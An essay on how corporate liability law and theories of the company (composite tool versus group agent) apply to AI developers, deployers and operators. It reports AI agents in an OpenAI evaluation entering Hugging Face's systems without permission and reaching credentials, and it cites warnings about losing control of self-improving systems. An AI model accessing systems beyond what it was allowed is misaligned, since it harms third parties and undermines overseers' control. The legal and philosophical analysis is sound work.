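# AI companies as dangerous tools: what the view implies for the liability of developers and operators

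## How companies answer for harm, and who is who in an AI service

Companies build and run most of the AI systems that people use, so when one of those systems injures somebody, drains an account or breaks into a computer, the victim usually claims against a company. Courts have long had rules for such claims, but those rules allow two different views of what a company is. On the first view, the company is a wrongdoer and must answer for what it did. On the second, it is a dangerous tool, closer to a crane or a lorry, and the people who owned and steered it should answer for the harm. The two views often lead to the same payment, but they differ when the company cannot pay or when a court has to find a guilty mind.

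In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves) in an internal evaluation when they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without permission. According to The Record, Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not sue, but a public interest law group later sued OpenAI, as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that a human intruder would have committed a series of crimes, but an AI system is not a person in law, and the American and English rules for convicting a company both require a human being with a guilty mind.

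Much of the argument since then concerns where an inquiry should begin. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling agents "rogue". They argue that a model's outputs result from processes and decisions for which humans are responsible, so investigators should start with the conduct of the organisations that developed and deployed the system. Investigators who start with the model's behaviour, they argue, risk building the company's defence for it. Starting with the organisations' conduct seems right, but the argument moves from the people who made the decisions to the company that should be accountable for them, and the theories of the company disagree about that step.

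### What incorporation does

Through late antiquity and the Middle Ages, a business generally had no legal existence apart from its owners, so anyone who won a lawsuit against it could pursue all of the owners' property. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, traces the modern corporation to the problems this caused. Owners who could lose all their property wanted close control over the business, so few businesses had more than a handful of owners. Such small groups could seldom raise enough money for the larger ventures of the colonial and industrial age.

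Incorporation creates a legal person, which is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Humans and companies are both legal persons. When founders incorporate an AI business, its trained models, computing contracts and cash belong to the company rather than to them, and a customer with a grievance sues the company. Shareholders normally have limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts.

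Suppose a company has assets of $10 million, and a court awards $50 million to people whom its service has harmed. The company pays what it has and fails. A shareholder who invested $100,000 loses that money and, short of unusual misconduct, nothing more. The victims bear the remaining $40 million. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Because it would not pay the full amount, the prospect of damages does not fully deter it.

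Scherer says the justification for all this is usefulness. Companies got rights of contract and property because those rights encouraged investment and made large transactions easier. That reasoning doesn't require a company to have a mind or to be capable of doing wrong in the way a human is.

### Civil claims, criminal charges and regulation

Civil liability is liability to the person harmed, who brings the claim and must show that it is more likely than not well founded. A successful claimant usually receives money (damages) or sometimes an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Criminal liability is liability to the state, whose prosecutor brings the charge and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, including, for most serious offences, a guilty mind.

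A company cannot go to prison, but Slabe argues that a criminal conviction publicly condemns its conduct, while even a large award of damages only moves money between two parties and leaves open whether the conduct was wrongful. The court can also put the company on probation and order it to build a compliance programme under supervision, and the conviction puts shareholders' capital and officers' careers at risk.

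Through regulation, a legislature or agency sets requirements for companies before harm occurs, such as running tests, reporting incidents or obtaining a licence. A company that fails to meet them can be penalised even if nobody has been harmed. Early examples for AI are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, which sets rules on publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. In the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it too soon to say in detail what effect such laws will have.

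A single event can raise all of these at once. When a US Senate subcommittee took up the Hugging Face incident, the law professor Paul Ohm said that existing law offered some ways to hold the company liable. A claimant might sue for negligence or over a defective product, and state and federal consumer-protection statutes forbid companies to deceive people or treat them unfairly. Criminal statutes would be harder to apply because they traditionally require proof of human intent. Ohm expected "a lot of confusing case law" and would have preferred a clear statute (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

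### Four kinds of civil liability

Most civil claims for harm that do not rest on a contract fall under tort law, which state judges have largely developed in the United States. Most of the debate about AI liability concerns four tort doctrines.

Negligence is liability for causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. It requires a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take such care not to harm certain people in certain ways. A driver who runs into a cyclist while reading a text message is liable, but a driver who was watching the road and driving at a sensible speed when the cyclist swerved in front of the car is not.

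Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm no matter how careful they were. A contractor who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if the crew took every precaution.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how much the defendant's care matters, whereas product liability depends on a defective product and vicarious liability on a relationship between two parties. Product liability holds producers and sellers responsible when a defective product causes harm. If the handle of a new kettle snaps and boiling water scalds the buyer, she can claim against the manufacturer without finding out who in the factory was careless. Vicarious liability makes one party, such as an employer, liable for a wrong done by another, such as an employee. If a bakery's delivery driver carelessly backs into a parked car on her round, the bakery has to pay for the damage,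 however well it trained her.

It is unsettled how much of this law applies to AI. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), only ordinary negligence clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Product liability depends on whether software is a product or a service, and no state court has clearly decided which. Even if courts ruled that software is a product, there would be gaps, because product liability rules cover commercial sale and distribution, and a model can do harm without either. Under vicarious liability, the bakery pays because its driver did wrong. An AI model is not an employee and, as the law stands, cannot commit a legal wrong, so a company cannot be vicariously liable for what its model does unless judges or legislators change the rule.

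### From developer to user

When a pharmacy puts a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines, at least four parties are involved in each answer, and each controls and can see different things.

The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. It chose the training data and methods, built in the safeguards and ran the tests before release. Unlike anyone further along the chain, it also knows what went into the data, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal evaluations. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security or the protection of trade secrets. But the developer cannot foresee everything the pharmacy's customers will type, no test before release covers every use, and researchers still cannot reliably explain why a model gave one answer and not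 another.

The model may well run on another company's computers. Several leading developers work closely with a few cloud companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. A cloud host controls the hardware and the customer's account. It can see who is renting how much computing power and can switch the service off, but it would not ordinarily read the conversations or know whether the advice in them was sound.

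The pharmacy is the deployer, the company that builds a model into a service and offers or uses that service. Its staff can write the system prompt, the standing instructions that steer the model in every conversation. They decide whether the assistant may look up prescriptions or place orders, and when a human pharmacist takes over. The pharmacy may also be able to fine-tune the model, or train it further on the pharmacy's own examples. It can read transcripts and complaints, but it cannot inspect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. It also has to rely largely on the developer's account of what the training data contains.

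Finally, the customer chooses what to ask and whether to act on the answer. The customer can also try to get around the safeguards with a carefully worded request, which is called jailbreaking. The customer sees almost nothing of the service beyond the text on the screen.

The operator is whoever runs the system when it acts. Here that is the pharmacy, but it would be the developer during the developer's own tests, or the user when someone runs an agent on a home computer. One company often fills several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it offers the public a chatbot built on its own model. The harmed party may have none of these roles. Hugging Face, for example, was neither a customer nor a participant in the evaluation that led to the intrusion.

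### In-house models, services and open weights

The pharmacy's assistant is one arrangement among several, and the developer's control varies a great deal between them.

Some models never leave the company. Developers use their most powerful systems in-house, mainly to speed up and automate AI research, as Ramakrishnan describes, and also to test other models. They might one day use them to trade on the financial markets, and may already be doing so without the public knowing. The developer controls everything about this in-house use, and outsiders see almost nothing of it. Because these models aren't sold, product liability is of little use to a stranger harmed by one. The Hugging Face incident arose from in-house use, and OpenAI was the developer, deployer and operator at once.

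Developers offer most frontier models to the public as a service. Users reach the model through a web page, while other companies' software sends it requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Because the developer keeps the weights, it can watch for suspicious patterns of use, require proof of age or profession for certain functions, correct flaws after release, and cut off a user or deployer. Ramakrishnan calls these measures decidedly imperfect but thinks they give substantial protection.

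In 2016 Scherer argued that strict liability suits technologies that behave predictably, but might fit learning systems badly because they would keep changing after they reached the consumer, when their makers no longer controlled them. But when a model is offered as a service, its makers still control it while consumers are using it.

His worry has more force for open weights. The developer posts the weights on the internet, where anyone can download them, copy them and run them on their own machines. A person with modest technical skill can then remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The developer cannot recall the model, does not see what people do with it, and cannot fix downloaded copies when a flaw is discovered later. A developer whose weights were stolen would be in much the same position. Open release also has real benefits. Researchers outside the large companies can examine the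 model directly, which some safety research requires, and the release may weaken a few firms' control over the technology. Developers can also choose a middle option called structured access, which gives trusted researchers or the people who run critical infrastructure fuller or earlier access than the general public gets.

### Harm that is hard to trace

An engineer can examine the broken kettle handle and find the crack, but researchers often cannot trace how a model with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers got from a particular input to a particular output. Bengio and colleagues give this as one reason liability is harder to assign. Companies add to the difficulty by not publishing full information about how they manage risks. *Acting with AI* (2026), a study of US tort law, notes a possible conflict of interest, because the developer or deployer most likely to face a claim also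 controls the main evidence.

In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the company detected the intrusion itself but learned only the following week that OpenAI was responsible, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Months later, according to Nguyen and colleagues, nearly everything known about the incident came from a few sources, including OpenAI's own report and a briefing by its security researchers. Yet the chain of parties involved was very short. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a longer one, in which one company supplies the training data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth deploys it, and a user then causes harm with it. A claimant would struggle to prove how much each of them contributed. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues more generally that liability law has assumed traceable chains of causes and identifiable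 human agency, and that AI systems unsettle both assumptions.

Nguyen and colleagues distrust this way of talking. They say AI companies would like everyone to find the question "Who is liable?" novel and exceptionally complex. They have a point about an incident in which one company filled every role, but it is weaker for a service with four suppliers and a user.

The *International AI Safety Report* takes a middle position. Bengio and colleagues accept that tort, contract and criminal law already apply to AI companies and that victims can seek compensation under them. But they consider it uncertain whether these laws can deal adequately with harm from AI, partly because such harm is hard to trace to specific design choices, and partly because model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. The growing use of agents with less human oversight adds to the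 uncertainty.

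## The company as a composite tool used by people

The composite tool view holds that a company is an instrument made up of people, rules, money and machines, and that the people who use it are responsible for what it does. Similarly, when a crane drops its load, investigators ask who was operating it, who maintained it and who decided to use it in a high wind, rather than blaming the crane.

No single text states the whole argument for this view. Parts of it come from philosophers who deny that companies can do moral wrong and from critics of corporate criminal law, and the rest comes from everyday thinking about dangerous objects. In order, the steps are:

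1. A company is an arrangement of people in roles, rules, capital, machines and software.
2. The arrangement has no will beyond the wills of the people in it.
3. So whatever a company "does", people do by using it.
4. A tool is dangerous if it multiplies the harm its user can do, or if it can misfire and do harm its user never intended.
5. An AI company is dangerous in both ways.
6. So its controllers (the directors, officers and dominant owners who decide what it does) owe the care that anyone owes who handles a dangerous tool.

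Few people would dispute the description of a company in step 1. Philosophers mostly argue about whether a company has a will of its own and, if it doesn't, whether all its actions are actions of people. The definition in step 4 fits how people already think about a chainsaw, which cuts much faster than a handsaw and can kick back at the person holding it.

Step 5 is a factual claim. The few people who run a large AI company can put a changed model in front of millions of users in a day, so their mistakes and bad intentions affect many more people than they otherwise would. The intrusion at Hugging Face looks like a misfire, since OpenAI's agents entered its systems during an internal OpenAI evaluation.

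The conclusion is harder to reach. Even if a company acts only through people, those people may not be the ones who control it, and the earlier steps don't settle how careful they have to be. Among philosophers, the closest match to the view is the "machine model" that Danley proposes in *Corporate Moral Agency*. He calls a company "more like a machine than an organism", because humans design, modify and operate it, and he would direct our concern to its operators and designers. His model supports the first three steps and helps to identify who should answer for the harm, but it doesn't set a standard of care.

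*Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), a student note in the William & Mary Law Review, takes a similar position on criminal law. It argues that companies have no free will and that the law should stop convicting them. On its view, prosecutors should instead look for individuals who used the company as an instrument and whose own free choice led to the crime. This argument supports steps 2 and 3, and a version of the conclusion limited to criminal blame.

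The view also appears in public debate. In 2025 a reader of the online magazine The Argument commented that companies are like giant marionettes, inert until their operators move them. The reader would still hold the company accountable, along with the people who control it. Holding the company accountable makes sense if the aim is to reach its money rather than to punish it.

### Who performs a company's acts

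In *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983), Velasquez argues that responsibility for an act belongs to the agent in whom it originates. An act originates in someone who formed the intention or plan and then carried it out through bodily movements under their direct control. A company has no mind to form a plan with and no body that it directly controls, so its acts must originate in the people who make it up.

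Volkswagen's diesel fraud shows how the test works. Engineers directed by managers designed devices that detected an emissions test and made the cars appear cleaner than they were. On Velasquez's account, the deception originated in the managers who planned it and the engineers who built it, and Volkswagen itself is not a further wrongdoer. Velasquez added in 2003 that individual members are always causally responsible for a corporate act, and that people who say a company "intends" something are only speaking as if it did.

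His 1983 summary sets aside acts done through negligence or omission. That matters for AI because the typical complaint is that a company tested too little or released too early, not that anyone planned the harm. In the composite tool argument, the idea of a misfire is meant to fill this gap. Someone who handles explosives carelessly is responsible for the explosion even if they didn't plan it.

In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that even if companies have beliefs and intentions, a company would nearly always have an excuse, because it cannot reject what its members put into it. They compare it to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he can only do the bad act. The comparison is open to doubt because the neuroscientist is an outsider who overrides an existing will, whereas people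 who believe in corporate agency would say that a company makes its own decisions through managers who follow the proper procedures.

Rönnegard (2024), in *Corporate Accountability. Not Moral Responsibility*, also regards corporate moral agency as a fallacy. In earlier work he based this view on autonomy alone. He argued that even if a company can be said to intend and act, it cannot do so autonomously, so it cannot bear moral responsibility separately from its members. He still holds that legislators can impose legal accountability on companies because it is useful, whether or not the companies deserve blame.

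Strudler (2023) raises a less sweeping doubt in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* (Law and Philosophy). He concedes that some groups may be agents with their own intentions and beliefs, but denies that a very large firm is one. He imagines three pirates who seize a ship and enslave its crew. The pirates agree to turn south, and one of them moves the wheel while the crew, unaware, scrub the deck. Only the pirates turned the ship. Strudler argues that most Volkswagen employees were in the crew's position. They fitted windscreens or served lunch, and nobody consulted them or told them about the fraud.

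Strudler considers the reply that the firm's managers simply are the company. If so, he says, blaming the company adds nothing to blaming the managers. He therefore looks for the responsible agents among the firm's leaders and the people they enlist. His argument only partly supports step 2, because he allows that a group of managers might have a will of its own, but it does support the claim that some people acted and the whole company did not.

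None of these arguments depends on a company being a tool. A company might lack a mind and still be something other than a tool, such as a group of people paid from the same source. The composite tool view also requires that somebody uses the company for a purpose, which is easy to show for three pirates with a ship but harder for a utility with 23,000 employees.

### Harm with many contributors

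In 2018 the Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed the town of Paradise, California, and the state's energy regulator blamed the utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) for failing to maintain a power line. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter in 2020. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* recounts that the chief executive who entered the plea had no connection with the company at the time of the fire. His predecessor had presumably not committed the kind of positive act that California's manslaughter and arson statutes require. Neither executive had chosen to leave those particular wires unmaintained, nor had the customers or the vast majority of employees.

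Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for cases in which so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems responsible for it. This could easily happen with an AI service. One team might filter the training data, another might write the safety tests, a manager might set the release date, and a customer's engineers might connect the model to a payment system. Each decision could look reasonable to the person making it, but together they could result in the model emptying someone's bank account.

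Some defenders of corporate responsibility would hold the company itself responsible so that no blame is left unassigned. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that a bad event doesn't create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must bear, and that sometimes nobody is to blame. That seems right about blame, but it doesn't help people who have lost a house.

Victims can be compensated, however, without first settling whether the company is to blame. PG&E's criminal fine was $3.5 million, while it settled civil claims with the victims of several fires for about $13.5 billion. Strudler, who would end the prosecution of companies, accepts that company funds may be used to pay for crimes that managers commit in their roles, arguing that shareholders took on that risk when they invested. A supporter of the composite tool view can similarly argue that a company's assets may be used to pay for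 harm without treating the company as guilty, just as the owner of a crane that crushes a house may have to sell the crane to pay for the damage.

The view also changes what investigators look for. They would ask who was in charge of inspections, what those people knew about the age of the line and whether they had asked for money to replace it, rather than search for someone who chose to neglect the wires. Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues, in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, describe a related method from the business ethicist Tobey Scharding, who breaks a business action down into each person's contribution and evaluates it from there. She applies the method to the fake accounts scandal at the bank Wells Fargo, and recommends examining how a workplace's values shape individual decisions.

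Still, no one will be liable for some harm. Mansell and colleagues also report the work of the philosopher Stephanie Collins, who discusses the vast area of floating plastic in the North Pacific, to which any one person's contribution is negligible. Collins accepts that there are "collective responsibility gaps", where we cannot assign the responsibility we might want to, but she thinks some kinds of group can bear some kinds of responsibility that do not reduce to the responsibility of individuals. Under the composite tool argument, there is no such group. If every controller of an AI company took reasonable care and the service did harm anyway, the victim would have no claim against them under step 6. Only a rule of strict liability would give the victim a claim, and that rule needs a separate justification.

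### A tool with no single user

Unlike a crane, which has one operator at a time, a listed company has thousands of shareholders, a board, several layers of managers and possibly a founder with special voting rights. Perhaps none of them could have brought about the harmful decision alone. Believers in group agents think that such a body can even act on a judgement that few or none of its members hold. Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, replies that members act strategically, so they control how the group forms its attitudes and are responsible for what it does. This is plausible for a board of nine directors who know one another's views, but it has little bearing on an employee who has no vote.

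A tool can have several users. Strudler expects a very large firm to contain several separate groups whose members make decisions together, such as one in accounting and another in research. On the composite tool view, each group would be responsible for the part of the company it controls.

Employment is a poor guide to who uses a company as a tool. Strudler imagines Gustav, who trims trees for Volkswagen as an employee, loses his job, and returns as a contractor to trim the same trees. It would be arbitrary to count his trimming as the company's act only while he was an employee. By the same reasoning, an outside investor who can dictate an AI company's release dates is a user of the company, while most of its engineers may not be.

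Someone harmed by an AI service can find the company's name on its website, but the emails showing who overruled the safety team are inside the company. If victims could sue only the people who had been in control, many would never find out whom to sue. People who hold the composite tool view therefore have a practical reason to keep the company as a defendant, even though they do not regard it as a wrongdoer.

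### Parts that can refuse

Unlike the parts of a crane, an employee can refuse or ignore an order. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* discusses at length *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.*, in which managers had told a purchasing agent not to take part in a boycott of a supplier. He threatened to withdraw the hotel's business anyway because he was angry at the supplier's representative. The trial judge told the jury that it could still hold the company liable. The note argues for punishing the purchasing agent, because he used a business apparatus to pursue a personal grudge.

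The composite tool view can accept that result, but only by treating the purchasing agent as a part of the tool and, for that moment, its user. The same goes for the Volkswagen engineers who followed instructions they could have refused, and who remained responsible for their own actions despite being components in somebody else's plan. The managers at Hilton may also bear some responsibility, since people who run an organisation know that staff sometimes disobey. That depends on whether reasonable care required them to check that the agent was following their instruction, or only to give it plainly.

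Calling companies tools also carries a moral danger, because it describes employees as components for somebody else to use. Velasquez had a similar worry about belief in corporate responsibility. He called it a "dangerous organicism", fearing that people who see the company as a whole person will sacrifice its members to it. Careful proponents of the tool view have to add that employees keep their own rights and duties.

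Employees' ability to refuse also makes the company a safer tool. An executive who wants to release a dangerous model needs engineers to prepare it, lawyers to approve the terms and staff to keep quiet about the test results, and any of them might object.

### When AI does much of the work

AI companies are now handing over some of this work to their own models. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Its estimate for February was under 1%. AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research, according to Dunya News in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The August estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, and Anthropic says that humans supervise the work.

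Replacing staff with software makes a company more like a tool in one way, because fewer people can choose whether to carry out a controller's order. A model may decline an instruction, but usually because its developer trained it to decline instructions of that kind. Fewer people also share the blame for the result, so executives who have replaced a department with software can't easily blame its failures on staff.

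But automation also undermines the premise that a company can act only through human beings, which Bhargava and Velasquez note neither side of the older debate denies. They argue that AI agents need no human "puppeteer" once someone has programmed them. They imagine a racist programmer who builds a system for approving mortgages and later gives up his racist beliefs. The system carries on rejecting the same applicants. If all the members of a racist organisation changed their minds, by contrast, they would begin to remove its racist policies. A heavily automated company could therefore go on doing something that no person in it wants, and step 3, on which people do whatever the company does, would no longer be true of all its acts.

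People at Anthropic decide what the research is for, pay for the computers and can stop a project. They may not choose each experiment, but a farmer can operate a driverless tractor without choosing each turn of the wheel. Bhargava and Velasquez's conclusion that humans do not operate AI agents "in any meaningful sense" therefore goes too far for the way AI companies work today.

So automation makes an AI company less like a handsaw, which moves only when the user moves it, and more like a machine that somebody has left running. Supporters of the composite tool view should amend step 3 to say that people either do what the company does or set it going and remain in charge of it. With that change, the argument depends less on what the controllers intended and more on how well they supervised. The controllers also have a heavier duty under the amended argument, because software has replaced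 colleagues who might have objected.

The amended argument holds only if the controllers can still understand the machine and switch it off. The Decoder describes a scenario in which Anthropic's systems improve themselves at a pace limited only by computing power. Anthropic warns that rare cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, could then become more common and less understood "until we lose control of them". At that point nobody would be using the company as a tool, and its controllers would be responsible for the earlier decision to let the process go so far.

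## The company as a person or an agent in its own right

Many people who reject the composite tool view say that a company is a person, by which they may mean any of three things. Every incorporated company is a legal person, able to own property and go to court in its own name. A company is also an agent if it acts on aims and judgements distinct from those of its members. It is a moral person if others can wrong it, which would give it rights that do not depend on its usefulness to anyone else.

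OpenAI is a legal person if it owns a server. It is an agent if it decided to run the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and this is not just shorthand for what some managers decided. It is a moral person if breaking it up would be unjust to OpenAI itself, whatever it meant for the staff and investors. Accepting one of these claims does not require accepting the others. A newborn baby can own property and has moral rights but makes no judgements about right and wrong. A cat pursues its own aims without being a legal person. Supporters of the composite tool view accept that companies are legal persons but deny that they are agents or moral persons.

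### What lawyers mean by a person

The fiction theory of legal personality holds that only human beings are really persons and that the law pretends a company is one. *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (Dewey, 1926) traces the theory to Pope Innocent IV, who reigned from 1243 to 1254. He held that nobody could excommunicate a cathedral chapter, the body of clergy attached to a cathedral, because a chapter has neither a body nor a will. The decree had to fall on each member of the clergy individually, and they would feel it far more than an abstract chapter would. Supporters of the tool view reason similarly when they hold the people in a company responsible rather than the company itself.

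Under the concession theory, a group has only the legal powers the state has granted it, and it doesn't matter whether the group is real or imaginary. The theory came from national governments that saw guilds and religious orders as rivals. The German jurist Otto von Gierke, by contrast, considered a corporate body "a living organism and a real person" with a will of its own.

Dewey thought courts could manage without any of these theories. He argued that, for legal purposes, "person" means whatever the law makes it mean. A wine can be dry without having the properties of dry solids, and a company can be a person in law without resembling a human being in any other way. In this sense, the word means only what the historian F. W. Maitland called a "right-and-duty-bearing unit".

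Dewey argues that trees are not legal persons because a tree would grow in the same way whatever duties a legislature gave it, whereas a company acts differently depending on its rights and duties. For example, an AI company's managers may test a model for another month if the company might otherwise have to pay damages. In his view, lawyers should therefore decide whether to create a right or duty by looking at its effects, and they need no theory of what a company fundamentally is.

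Dewey supports this with examples of lawyers using each theory for opposite ends. Some treated trade unions as real persons in order to make them liable. Others denied that unions were persons, which protected union funds, since the individual members had no property worth seizing. Innocent had used the fiction theory to reach every member of a chapter, but the same theory later shielded joint-stock companies, because courts could not easily reach their changing shareholders and an entity without a soul supposedly could not commit a wrong. Dewey remarks that in such conditions "it is very convenient to do business as a fiction".

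The composite tool view is open to the same abuse. A company's lawyers could argue that a tool cannot be guilty, while each director's lawyers argue that their client decided nothing alone. Dewey's argument doesn't refute the view, but it means the view's supporters have to specify which people owe which duties, because calling a company a tool doesn't settle that.

MacDonald (2009) argues in *Why Corporations Must be Legal Persons* that without legal personhood, only wealthy individuals could do business on a large scale. But Lamoreaux and Novak point out, in their *Introduction* to a volume on American corporations, that these companies could always own property and go to court but never had the full rights of natural persons. They quote Chief Justice John Marshall, who in 1819 called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible".

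Critics often blame corporate personhood for *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision in which the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on companies' political spending. The Court mentioned the concept only once in 57 pages, according to Business Ethics Blog's *Corporate Personhood and Citizens United* (2010), although the dissenting judges thought the majority must have assumed it. Abolishing legal personhood would deprive victims of a defendant. Scholars Strategy Network's *Corporations, Animals, and Legal Personhood* calls the decision a travesty but argues that companies should remain legal persons, because the threat of lawsuits is a crucial check on them.

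### French on how companies decide

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that companies are agents because of the way they make decisions. On a common theory of action that goes back to David Hume, people act when a belief and a desire together cause and explain what they do. For example, a man who wants to stay dry and believes it is raining picks up an umbrella. French thought a company could have the equivalent of beliefs and desires.

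French located a company's reasons for acting in its internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of who holds which position and answers to whom, and rules, usually found in company policy, that determine which decisions count as the company's own. For example, an AI company's release committee might approve a model because the head of sales wants a bonus and the chief scientist wants to beat a rival. The minutes leave out these motives and record that the company aims to release models whose measured risk is below a set limit, and that this model meets the limit. On French's account, that aim and that belief are the company's reason for releasing the model, even if nobody on the committee cared about either.

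French's test seems narrower than American criminal law. In the Hilton Hotels case, the purchasing agent made his threat in defiance of his instructions, so French would have little reason to call it the company's intentional act. The jury could still hold the company liable.

French also claimed that companies are "full-fledged moral persons" (quoted in the lecture notes *Corporate Moral Agency*) and can have the privileges, rights and duties of moral persons. His critics thought this absurd and concluded that the theory behind it must be flawed. *Zombies Incorporated*, a paper on the moral standing of companies, recounts that French eventually gave up the original version of his view and accepted that the case for moral agency could be separated from the case for moral personhood.

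A supporter of the tool view can accept nearly all of the story about the release committee. People wrote the policy in advance so that the committee would follow it, much as an engineer sets a valve to open at a certain pressure. A stronger argument for corporate agency would need a case where the structure produces a judgement that the members do not hold.

### Three directors and one model

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe such cases. Suppose a board's three directors, A, B and C, agree that the company should release a model if and only if it has passed its safety tests and the monitoring system is ready, but disagree about whether each condition is met.

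| | Did the model pass its tests? | Is monitoring ready? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each director's views are consistent, yet a majority accepts each of the two conditions and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the board votes on each condition separately and applies its agreed rule, it releases a model that two of the three directors would hold back.

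If the board voted only on whether to release the model, it would decide against release. But if a regulator then asked which condition the model had failed, the board could not give a reason that most directors accept, because a majority believes that the model passed its tests and a majority believes that monitoring is ready. A company that has to explain its decisions to regulators, investors and courts therefore has some reason to vote on each condition and accept the result.

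Under that procedure, the directors' views on the release don't determine the board's decision. Suppose B changes his mind about both facts, and now believes that monitoring is ready but that the model failed its tests. He and C still oppose release, and A still favours it. But the board now finds, by two votes to one, that the model failed its tests, so it reverses its decision and holds the model back.

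With three conditions, the board can even release a model that every director wants to hold back. Suppose it also requires legal clearance, and each of the three directors thinks a different condition is unmet. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so the board releases the model.

List and Pettit proved general results of this kind. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) explains that the members' attitudes may determine the group's attitudes, but the group's attitude on a question is not generally determined by the members' attitudes on that question alone. He concludes that responsibility for what the group does may not always pass to its members.

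List also draws on social science, where economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. He argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. He defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its environment to pursue them. A well-organised company meets this definition, unlike a crowd of pedestrians.

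### How the tool view can reply

In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) uses a point about strategic members against both List and Pettit's realism and corporate responsibility. The point applies directly to this board. If B knows how the others will vote, he can stop the release by voting that the model failed its tests, even though he believes it passed. C can stop it by voting that monitoring isn't ready. So the board releases the model only if B and C each fail to foresee the outcome or choose to vote honestly and accept it.

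Somebody also chose the voting procedure. B and C could have asked for a final vote on the release, or put their objections in writing. A court can ask whether a reasonable director who could see that most of the board opposed the release would have done so. The court therefore still has people to question, despite the paradox. But the paradox does refute the idea that a company's decision is always what some person in it, or most of them, wanted. Supporters of the tool view should give up that idea. They lose little by doing so, since any complicated machine can produce a result that nobody intended.

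List's definition of agency is also broader than a critic of the tool view would want. List (2019) allows in *Group Responsibility* that even a thermostat can be interpreted as an agent, because it registers the temperature, has a target and acts to reach it. A thermostat is a tool, so a company that is an agent only in this sense can be a tool as well. The two views therefore conflict only if companies are capable of moral agency.

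Moen's reply works best for a board of three. In a company with forty committees, the people who approve the tests may never learn how the monitoring team voted, and none of them may be able to foresee the release.

### The ferry and the missing culprit

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank and almost 200 people died. An official inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had very bad safety standards at every level. The courts looked for an individual culprit, and List notes that no one was held legally responsible in proportion to the harm. He and Pettit think the company itself should have been.

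List argues that something can be responsible only if it can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and has control over its choices. The gap in responsibility is therefore not enough to make a company responsible, just as a hurricane is not responsible for damage merely because no human is to blame. He thinks some companies meet these conditions because their procedures, such as ethics committees and compliance departments, let them weigh moral reasons and respond to them, which means outsiders can argue with these companies.

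This test has the awkward result that the worse a company's organisation is, the weaker the case for blaming it. In the ferry case, a company in which sloppiness had spread from top to bottom may have lacked the procedures that List requires. List's answer is to impose the requirement in advance, by allowing powerful companies to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. Legislators could also require them to hold enough assets or insurance to pay fines and compensation.

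List holds that people inside the company share responsibility if they knowingly carried out the act, authorised it as directors or owners, or designed the organisation that produced it. A supporter of the tool view could use the same criteria to decide whom to investigate. They would disagree with List only about whether the company can bear any blame beyond what these people bear.

### List's proposal for AI systems

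List regards a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures rather than electronics. If suitably organised companies can be responsible, he sees no reason in principle why AI systems could not be. He therefore proposes a similar rule for AI, under which regulators would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or if legal representatives have accepted full responsibility for what the systems do. Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes, but he has in mind areas such as medicine, finance, transport and war.

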